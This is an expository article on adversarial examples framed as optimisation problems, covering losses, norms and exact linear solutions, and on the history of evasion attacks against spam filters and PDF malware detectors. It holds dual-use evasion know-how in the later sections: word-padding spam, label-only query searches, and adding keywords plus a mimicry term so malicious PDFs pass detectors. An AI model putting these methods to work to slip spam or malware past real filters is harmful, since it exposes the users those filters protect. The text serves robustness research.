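# Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem: margin losses, norm-bounded perturbations and the origins of gradient-based attacks

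## What an adversarial example is and how it becomes an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner after they add noise too faint to see. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to compute the change. The term dates from work on deep image networks in 2013, though researchers were already attacking spam filters in a similar way in 2004.

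Let x be the original input and δ the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. Finding a good δ is an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises or maximises some quantity, subject to limits on what they may do. The choice of quantity matters a good deal.

### The classifier from the attacker's side

A classifier takes in a vector x of d numbers. For a grey-scale image, these are the brightness values of the pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked image classifiers including Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so d = 268,203.

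From x the classifier computes K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, one for each class. These are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, because softmax preserves order. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the first probability to 0.87 but does not change the label. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, changes no decision and therefore no adversarial example.

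Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to make a loss small on known examples. An attack uses the same loss, but, as Mądry and colleagues put it, the attacker treats the weights as fixed and optimises over the input. As Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the output responds to each weight, also computes how it responds to each coordinate of the input x. The gradient with respect to x has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

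Computing the gradient directly requires the model's architecture and weights. An attack that uses them is called white-box; in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative and realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original. Both kinds of attack target a classifier that is already trained and in use. Adding malicious data to the training set is a different attack, called poisoning.

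Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label t, while an untargeted attack accepts any label other than the correct one, y. Running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input gives an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate shortcut for this procedure.

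### Why the label needs a stand-in

An attacker cannot use gradients to optimise the label directly, because the label is a step function of the input. It is constant within each region of input space and jumps at the boundaries between regions, so its gradient is zero inside a region and undefined at a boundary. Brightening or darkening one pixel of the pig image by 0.001 still gives the label "pig", so the attacker cannot tell from the label which change is better. The attacker therefore needs a continuous quantity that changes even when the label does not.

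One candidate is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit:

m(x) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the margin is 1. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so an untargeted attacker tries to push it below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the correct logit minus the gradient of the largest other logit. The margin has a kink wherever the class with the largest other logit changes.

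For a target class t the corresponding attack objective is a margin loss:

f(x) = max( (max over i ≠ t of z_i) − z_t , 0 )

This loss falls as the score of class t approaches that of the leading class, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. Because the loss is cut off at zero, the attacker gains nothing by raising t's score further. Replacing the zero with −κ, for some positive κ, makes the attacker continue until t leads by κ. An untargeted version is max(m(x), 0).

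The other candidate is the loss that most classifiers already use in training, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Substituting the softmax formula gives

−log p_y = log( 1 + sum over i ≠ y of exp(z_i − z_y) )

Training minimises cross-entropy, and an untargeted attacker tries to increase it. With two classes, the sum in the loss has a single term, exp(−m), where m is the margin. Cross-entropy therefore decreases as the margin grows, and both objectives give the same ranking of inputs by how close they are to an error. With three or more classes the rankings can differ, because cross-entropy includes the scores of all the wrong classes, while the margin includes only the highest of them.

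Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a case where maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example within the attacker's reach. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At point A the correct class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each. At point B the correct class has 0.49, one wrong class has 0.51 and the rest have 0. The classifier is right at A and wrong at B, but cross-entropy is about 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises it picks A.

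Cross-entropy works in training because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the classification error (one for a wrong label, zero for a right one), so pushing it low enough forces the error down too. An attacker maximises the loss instead, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the margin avoids this problem. If the largest value of z_j − z_y over all wrong classes j and all permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it gives an adversarial example. Otherwise, no permitted perturbation does.

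The proposition concerns the true maximum, which no attack is guaranteed to find in a deep network, and points A and B are hypothetical. How often such pairs of points occur in real networks is an empirical question. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that attacks based on cross-entropy will sometimes miss adversarial examples that exist, however much computing power they use.

### Measuring the change

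The limits on the attacker need a measure of size, and nearly all of this literature uses the Lp norms. For p of 1 or more,

‖δ‖_p = ( |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p )^(1/p)

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the limit, L∞, is the size of the largest single change. L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all. It is not a true norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. Papers also count it differently. Carlini and Wagner count an altered colour pixel once, while in an earlier attack they compare against, each of the pixel's three colour values is counted separately.

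The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. If an attacker changes all 268,203 values of an Inception image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the change has an L∞ norm of about 0.004, an L2 norm of about 2.0 and an L1 norm of about 1,050. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a change for which these three norms all equal 1. The first change is therefore 255 times smaller than the second under L∞ but about twice as large under L2.

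The perturbed input x + δ must also be valid, which for images means that every coordinate stays between 0 and 1. This limit is called the box constraint.

### The two problems

An attacker can now ask for the smallest change that alters the label, or for the most damaging change of a given size. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, uses the names minimum-norm and fixed-budget. (Other papers have their own; Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, for instance, write of the min-radius form and the max-loss form.)

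| | Minimum-norm problem | Fixed-budget problem |
|---|---|---|
| Find δ to | minimise ‖δ‖ | maximise a loss L(x + δ, y) |
| Subject to | label of x + δ differs from y | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Box constraint | x + δ in [0, 1]^d | x + δ in [0, 1]^d |
| Result | a distance for each input | success or failure at budget ε |

In the targeted versions, the label of x + δ must equal t, or the loss measures closeness to t.

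An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would also answer the fixed-budget question for every ε. If δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x, an adversarial example exists within budget ε exactly when ‖δ*‖ ≤ ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Frontiers* to define robust accuracy as a curve that gives, at each ε, the share of test inputs for which ‖δ*‖ > ε. For example, if five test images have minimal distances of 0 (already misclassified), 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1.0. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each ε.

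A minimum-norm attack must first find a misclassified point and then shrink its distance from x, which *AttackBench* describes as the more complex task. Croce and Hein note that the minimum-norm problem is non-convex and NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Exact solvers exist for some types of network but do not scale to large ones. The perturbation a successful attack finds may therefore be larger than the true minimum, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

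### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier, with the box constraint set aside for a moment, the minimum-norm problem has an exact answer that fits on one line. Take two classes, and let the margin be

m(x) = w·x + b

where w is the weight vector of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. Adding δ turns the margin m into m + w·δ. The classifier reaches a tie when w·δ = −m, and any further step in the same direction changes the label. (Croce and Hein count the tie itself as a change, which saves having to say "just beyond" each time.)

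How far can a perturbation of a given size lower the margin? Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on products of vectors, gives

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's. Since the attacker needs |w·δ| to be at least m, it follows that

‖δ‖_p ≥ m / ‖w‖_q

and for each norm there is a perturbation that meets the bound exactly. In L2 it points straight at the boundary: δ = −m·w / ‖w‖₂². In L∞ every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount m / ‖w‖₁, each against the sign of its weight. In L1 the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight. So the smallest perturbation has a size equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

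The vector w = (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5, an L1 norm of 7 and an L∞ norm of 4. With a margin of 2, the distances are 2/5 = 0.4 in L2, 2/7 ≈ 0.286 in L∞ and 2/4 = 0.5 in L1.

| Norm to minimise | δ | its L1 norm | its L2 norm | its L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.56 | **0.40** | 0.32 |
| L∞ | (−0.286, 0.286) | 0.571 | 0.404 | **0.286** |
| L1 | (0, 0.5) | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

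Each of the three perturbations lowers the margin by exactly 2. For the first, 3 × (−0.24) + (−4) × 0.32 = −0.72 − 1.28 = −2. Each is the smallest of the three under its own norm, but not under the other two.

This mathematics predates adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) separated two sets of points using a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied the L2 formula to classifiers and extended it to several classes, where the attacker computes the quotient for each wrong class and takes the smallest. The wrong class with the highest logit is not always the nearest. If one wrong class trails by 2 with a dual norm of 5, and another trails by 3 with a dual norm of 10, the second is closer, at 0.3 against 0.4. The quotient also removes the problem of the missing unit, because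 doubling all the logits doubles both the margin and the weights, which leaves the quotient unchanged.

The box constraint can change the optimal perturbation. Suppose the input in the example is x = (0.1, 0.5). The L2 solution would lower the first coordinate to −0.14, which is not a valid pixel value. If we clip it to 0, the margin drops by only 1.58 and the label doesn't change. The best valid perturbation lowers the first coordinate by 0.1, to 0, and raises the second by 0.425. Its length is 0.437 instead of 0.4. In L∞ the minimum rises further, from 0.286 to 0.425, while the L1 solution already fits in the box.

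A deep network is nonlinear, but it may be nearly linear close to a given input, where the gradient of the margin replaces w. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient then estimates the distance to the boundary. This estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

### The penalty weight between the two problems

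In the minimum-norm problem the changed label is a constraint, and a step function is as awkward there as it is in an objective. A common way round it is to move the constraint into the objective as a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ in [0, 1]^d

where f is a margin loss and c > 0 fixes the price of falling short of the new label. This is Carlini and Wagner's form. The 2013 attack on image networks attached the weight to the distance instead, so there a larger c meant a smaller perturbation.

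The penalised problem connects the other two. Suppose δ_c solves it exactly for some c. No perturbation of the same or smaller norm can have a lower f, because it would then have a lower penalised objective than δ_c. So δ_c also solves the fixed-budget problem with ε = ‖δ_c‖ and −f as the loss to maximise. If f(x + δ_c) is also zero, then by the same reasoning no smaller perturbation brings f to zero, and δ_c solves the minimum-norm problem. Increasing c moves the solution from small perturbations that fail to larger ones that succeed.

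In the linear example, again without the box, an L2 perturbation of length r in the best direction lowers the margin from 2 to 2 − 5r, so the attacker minimises r + c(2 − 5r) for r between 0 and 0.4. If c is below 0.2, each unit of length adds more to this objective than the lower margin removes, so the best r is 0. Above 0.2, the solution jumps to the boundary at r = 0.4. No value of c makes a length between these two the only solution. If the attacker penalises the square of the length, as both the 2013 attack and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack do, the best r is 2.5c, which rises smoothly until it reaches 0.4 at c = 0.16.

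For a deep network, nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attacker solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the smallest one that still changes the label. Liang and colleagues caution that penalty methods do not guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraint. The optimiser may stop at a compromise where the label has not changed, which does not show that no adversarial example exists.

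### What the norm stands for

The opening definition referred to a person who would still give the right label. Both optimisation problems use the norm in place of that person's judgement, on the assumption that people would not notice a change with a small norm, or that it at least would not alter their answer.

Carlini and Wagner use Lp norms because earlier work had treated them as reasonable approximations of perceptual distance, but they acknowledge that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". An Lp bound can be too strict. Rotating a photograph of an animal by a few degrees changes many pixel values, some by a lot, but a person would still give it the same label. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and translations among the changes that norm bounds fail to capture, and they advise choosing the set of permitted perturbations separately for each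 domain. For a malware detector, the natural requirement is that the altered file still runs and does its harm, and it hardly matters whether a human would notice the edit.

The assumption matters most in the minimum-norm problem, which has a solution whenever some valid input receives another label. For the pig, a real photograph of an airliner satisfies every constraint, and only the minimisation gives the attacker a reason to look for a closer image. In the two-coordinate example, the nearest change of label was 0.4 away on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white, a difference anyone looking at two such pixels would see. The formula gives the distance to the boundary, but someone still has to decide whether that distance is small enough for the result to count as an adversarial example.

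## Spam and PDF malware filters, 2004–2013

The researchers who first treated evasion as an optimisation problem studied filters that classify inputs as malicious or legitimate, and an attacker who wants a malicious input to pass as legitimate. They measured a perturbation by how much it disadvantaged the attacker, for example by counting the added words, because a spammer cares less about whether readers notice a change than about how it affects the advertisement. A message with forty stray words at the bottom looks odd, but it still sells the product.

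### Which words get a message through

Many spam filters of the time used naive Bayes. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence. On a logarithmic scale these add up:

log [ P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) ] = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + sum over i of log [ P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legitimate) ]

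Here x_i records whether word i occurs in the message. The filter blocks the message if the total, the log-odds of spam, exceeds a threshold. A word that occurs mostly in legitimate mail contributes a negative term, so a spammer can lower the total by adding such words without changing the sales pitch. Finding these words is hard because they depend on the mail used to train the filter.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the email filter POPFile, demonstrated a way to get spam past a filter at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. The evil filter was an early surrogate model, a substitute for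 the model under attack.

The attack needed 10,000 messages because a spammer normally has no access to a user's mail. In the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*, Becker (2004) quotes Tim Peters's remark that a spammer who could read someone's personal training data would already control the machine. An easier method is to guess which words the filter treats as legitimate. Graham-Cumming (2004) reported in the same thread that he had looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his own address on the internet, and that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than the 10,000 messages, but he considered it practical.

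In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took one short spam message and added random words, either from a whole dictionary or from a list of common English words. With 100 common words added, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate and labelled the other 57 unsure. With 100 dictionary words, it classified none as legitimate and labelled 978 unsure. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests. All the versions came from a single message, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger trial.

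### The cheapest camouflage

These attacks proceed by trial and error. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, computed the best change instead. They describe spam filtering as a game in which the classifier and the adversary each have costs and payoffs. Changing feature i from x_i to x_i′ costs the adversary W_i(x_i, x_i′), and getting a spam message through earns a fixed reward. If LO(x_i) is the term that feature i contributes to the log-odds, and the gap is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold, the adversary's problem is to

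minimise the sum of W_i(x_i, x_i′), subject to the sum of [ LO(x_i) − LO(x_i′) ] ≥ gap

This is a minimum-norm problem with a table of costs in place of the norm. The adversary makes the change only if its cost is below the reward, so the reward also acts as a budget.

When every word costs the same to add, the spammer adds words in order of how strongly they indicate legitimate mail. Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose the spammer has to lower the log-odds by 10. One word lowers it by 9 and costs 3, while two others lower it by 5 each and cost 2 each. The first word gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, but it falls 1 short, and adding either of the others brings the total cost to 5. The two weaker words together reach 10 at a cost of 4. In general this is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to whole steps and then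 use dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions for smaller reductions.

The attack was tested on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer's reward for getting a message past the filter was 20, so it could add or replace up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each, or add up to 200 characters at 0.1 each, before the cost exceeded the reward. Without an attack, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages.

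| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by plain naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add words, at 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adapted filter is the classifier's response to the adversary in the game. For each message x′, it finds the original spam messages that the adversary would have changed into x′ and adds up their probabilities. If the total is high, x′ is probably spam, even if its words look innocent.

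The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the generous assumption that the filter has exact information about the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer still believes the old filter is in place. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for many rounds, with each side responding to the other. When the spammer could add words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer used heavily stopped counting as legitimate, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became useful again.

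### Searching with labels only

The spammer in this game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker sees only labels, as a spammer does who sends messages to a test account and checks which ones arrive. The attacker has one input that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal message x⁰ that makes the best sales pitch. The aim is to find an accepted input with the lowest cost

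cost(x) = sum over i of c_i · |x_i − x_i⁰|

where c_i is the price of changing feature i. This is the L1 norm of the perturbation with a weight for each coordinate.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attack first recovers the weights. The attacker changes the blocked input's features one by one to match the accepted input. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. Since rescaling all the weights doesn't change the decisions, the attacker can set this weight to 1 or −1. A binary search on that feature finds a point almost on the boundary, and moving the feature one more unit gives a point whose score is about 1 away from the threshold. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features separately until the label flips. A feature that has to move 4 units to close a gap of 1 has a weight of 1/4 in absolute value.

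Once the attacker has the weights, they return to x⁰ and change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change. The L1 solution in the previous section also changed only one coordinate, and the penalties only affect which one. Lowd and Meek prove that this method comes as close to the minimum total penalty as the attacker likes, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

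Words in an email are harder to work with, because each word is either present or absent, so the attacker can change the most useful one only once. Lowd and Meek show that with such features even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Their attack avoids this problem by starting from the accepted message and moving it back towards x⁰. It undoes changes one at a time, or swaps two changes for a single new one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If it had more, some other accepted message would have fewer than half as many changes, and that message's most useful change would achieve more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the attack would have found that swap.

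They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model, with almost 290,000 features on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The attacker could change only English words, taken either from a dictionary of 23,000 or from one of two lists of 1,000. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With the dictionary, the attack changed a median of 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum-entropy filter. The number of changed words was within 17% of the true minimum more than half the time, and never exceeded it by more than 50%.

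The number of queries was less practical, with a median of 261,000 for naive Bayes with the dictionary and about 6.5 million in the worst run. With the 1,000 most frequent words, the medians fell to 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but the attacker had to change a few more words. These figures leave out the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected domain knowledge to cut the number of queries considerably.

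### How far convexity reaches

An attacker can find an evading input close to the one they would prefer to send without knowing the whole decision boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) used this to extend evasion attacks beyond linear models. A convex-inducing classifier divides the input space into two sets, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Examples include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and raise an alarm outside it.

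Suppose the malicious set is convex and contains the ideal input x⁰. The inputs whose L1 distance from x⁰ is at most C form a diamond-shaped body. With D features, this body has only 2 × D corners, each of which changes a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier labels all of them malicious, then by convexity the whole body is malicious, and any evading input must be farther than C from x⁰. If it labels a corner legitimate, that corner is an evading input at distance exactly C. Either result narrows the range of possible values for the minimum evasion distance, and a binary search on C narrows it further.

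With 100 features and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 100, the search needs six rounds of at most 200 queries, or 1,200 in all, to come within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues give a refined version that needs fewer, and prove that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features. By contrast, recovering the boundary of a general convex set can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features.

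An L2 ball has no corners, so the attacker may need exponentially many queries to enclose it. Nelson and colleagues show that minimising L2 cost can require that many when the malicious set is convex. If the legitimate set is convex instead, the L1 ball may touch it between corners, so the corner test can fail. For that case they give a randomised search that handles any convex cost with polynomially many queries.

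The argument fails without convexity, because all 200 corners can be malicious while a pocket of legitimate inputs lies between them, much closer to x⁰. The earlier methods depend on even more structure. Dalvi and colleagues' method requires the contributions of the features to add up, and Lowd and Meek's requires each feature to have one weight that holds everywhere. In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can neither work out each feature's contribution separately nor measure a fixed weight for it.

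### The turn to gradients

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov published their attempts to evade a detector they had built for malicious PDF files. One version of the detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that in its nonlinear form scores an input by its similarity to selected training samples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that the most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past this version. For a while it seemed possible that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion, and Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinear transformation inside the SVM was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation because the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure didn't show whether an attack designed for a nonlinear one would also fail.

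An attacker who can compute the gradient does not need to invert anything, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest at each point, even if that direction changes a short distance away. Golland (2001), in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, had already followed such directions to interpret classifiers. Her discriminative direction, which she developed for statistical shape analysis, moves a point towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible.

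Biggio, Corona, Nelson, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2017) say this technique inspired the attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was first published in 2013 and posted as a preprint in 2017. Researchers also used gradients to attack deep image networks in 2013, and Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from that work.

### Why cross the boundary by a wide margin

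A two-class classifier computes a score g(x), called the discriminant function. It labels x malicious if g(x) is zero or more and legitimate if g(x) is negative. For a malicious input, g therefore plays the same role as the margin. Biggio and colleagues start from a malicious sample x⁰ and look for an altered version x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where the function d measures the distance between two inputs and d_max is the budget. The distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, so it varies with the application.

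Dalvi, Lowd, Nelson and their co-authors stopped at the least modified input that changes the label. Biggio and colleagues instead have the attacker use the whole budget to push g as low as possible, because a defender can respond by moving the threshold. If an altered file has a score of −0.01, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.02 catches it again, with a few extra false alarms. To catch a file with a score of −1, the defender would have to move the threshold so far that many legitimate files might be flagged too. The constant κ in the margin loss of the previous section serves a similar purpose.

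Biggio and Roli later made this into a general criticism. In their view, minimal perturbations measure how sensitive a classifier is, while a security test should give the attacker a perturbation budget and let them aim for maximum confidence within it. The tester then repeats the attack with increasing budgets and plots how detection declines. For multiclass classifiers, Biggio and Roli minimise the margin.

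The criticism has less force when only the label counts and the attacker knows the classifier. The exact minimum distance for each input then gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size, and an error counts the same however confident it is. A more confident error helps the attacker when the defender can shift the threshold, or when the attacker knows g only approximately and needs a margin for error.

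### An attacker with a copy

Biggio and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker, both of whom know the features and the type of classifier. The attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the trained model and can compute g directly, while the attacker with limited knowledge has neither the trained model nor its training data.

The second attacker cannot mount a white-box attack, so they collect new samples from the same kind of source, for example by gathering emails or monitoring network traffic. If the target classifier gives feedback, the attacker submits the samples and records the labels it returns, in order to copy its decisions, including its errors. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these labels and minimises the surrogate's score ĝ(x) in place of g(x), hoping that the result also fools the target.

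Gradient descent on the surrogate ĝ can fail even when ĝ closely approximates the target classifier g. Training constrains a classifier's score near the training samples but very little elsewhere. The descent may enter a region without samples and stop where ĝ is flat but may still be positive. Even if ĝ is negative there, the attacker has little reason to expect g to be negative too, because neither model had training data in that region.

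Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards resemblance to legitimate samples:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · sum over legitimate x_i of k((x − x_i)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples the attacker has collected. The kernel k is largest when x coincides with x_i and falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. Together the kernels estimate how densely legitimate samples lie around x, so minimising F pulls the altered input towards regions where they are common. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. The weight λ sets the term's strength, and setting λ = 0 removes it.

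With mimicry, the path no longer follows the steepest descent of ĝ, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score, but the path is less likely to end in an empty region.

### The gradients and the algorithm

The attack requires the gradient of g, and Biggio and colleagues derive it for three kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is w at every point.

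An SVM has the score

g(x) = b + sum over i of α_i · y_i · k(x, x_i)

where the x_i are training samples, y_i is +1 or −1 according to their class, the α_i are weights from training, and k is now the SVM's own kernel. The gradient is the same sum with the gradient of k in place of k. For the widely used RBF kernel, k(x, x_i) = exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), that gradient is

−2γ · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) · (x − x_i)

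Far from every training sample, all the exponentials are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

The neural network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit k computes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights v_ki and passes it through a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the hidden values s_k and weights w_k. (Since the output is never negative, the threshold has to be a value such as 0.5 instead of 0.) The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to input i:

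∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · sum over k of w_k · s_k(1 − s_k) · v_ki

The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 at the boundary, where g = 0.5. If the weighted sum entering the output unit is 10, g is 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.000045. This alone makes the slope some 5,500 times smaller for a sample that the network confidently labels malicious than for one at the boundary.

The algorithm itself is short:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and scale it to length 1.
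2. Take a step of size t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until F hardly changes.

The stopping test in the printed algorithm appears to contain a sign error. It ends the loop when F(new) − F(old) is less than a small positive constant. A step that lowers F makes this difference negative, so the loop would stop after the first such step. The test makes sense if the two terms are swapped, because the attack then stops once F decreases by less than the constant.

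When a feature can take only whole-number values, such as the number of times a keyword occurs, the attacker picks the neighbouring permitted point that lowers F and whose direction best matches the descent direction. Neither version guarantees the best solution, because g may have several local minima. Biggio and colleagues gave up the guarantee that the convex methods provided so that they could attack any classifier with a usable gradient.

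### Turning a 3 into a 7

Their first demonstration uses MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. A linear SVM trained on 100 images separates 3s from 7s, with 3 as the malicious class. The attacker has perfect knowledge and can change the image by an L1 norm of up to 5000/255, or about 19.6, enough to turn nearly 20 pixels from black to white. Each iteration changes the image by 10/255, so the attack reaches this limit after 500 iterations.

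Without mimicry, the score drops quickly and the classifier soon labels the 3 as a 7, although the altered image hardly resembles a 7. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score falls more slowly, and the final image looks like a mixture of the two digits. Mimicry brings no advantage against this classifier because the attack already succeeds without it. The blended digit also may not count as an adversarial example, since a person might no longer be sure that it is a 3.

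Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but according to the 2013 paper, the target was an SVM with a linear kernel. The paper's evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from its other experiment.

### PDF malware

A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, scripts and fonts, and keywords in the file describe them. The detectors in this experiment count how often each keyword occurs and classify the file from the counts. Removing an object can corrupt a file, but the format makes it easy to append a new version with extra objects. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker increase the counts but not reduce them, which adds the constraint x ≥ x⁰ in every coordinate. They measure distance in the L1 norm, so d_max is the maximum number of keywords the attacker may add.

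They used 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 benign files from the web. They randomly split the 1,000 files into training and testing halves five times and averaged the results. Each training half yielded about 100 keywords, and they capped each keyword's count at 100. For the limited-knowledge attack, they trained surrogates on only 100 files instead of 500, with labels from the target classifier. They measured the share of malicious files that each detector missed at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, for budgets of 0 to 50 added keywords.

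The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions, whatever its regularisation setting. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack raises the count of one keyword to the cap before moving to the next best, which is again the L1 solution for a linear classifier. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files.

The SVM with an RBF kernel took a larger budget to evade than the linear one, but it too missed more files as the budget grew. In Šrndić and Laskov's earlier test, a classifier of this type had stopped all but 0.025% of the files. The comparison is loose because the two detectors used different features and data, but it supports Biggio and Roli's point that the earlier attack was a poor test of a nonlinear model. They add that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors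 were vulnerable.

Neural networks seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions of g, where the attack stopped after a few iterations for most malicious files. The algorithm scales every gradient to length 1, so a small slope does not shorten the steps. But g barely changes between steps in a flat region, so a test for small decreases in F will end the search early.

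With the mimicry term switched on, both the perfect-knowledge and the limited-knowledge attacker evaded the networks far more often. The term's weight, λ, was set to 500 so that it could compete with g. This equals the number of nearest legitimate samples used in the density estimate (50) times the bandwidth (10). Where g is flat, the density of legitimate files still has a slope, which the attack can follow until it reaches a region where g falls as well. The networks had therefore appeared robust because of the attacker's choice of objective, even though evading inputs existed within the budget. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner encountered a related problem with vanishing gradients in deep networks.

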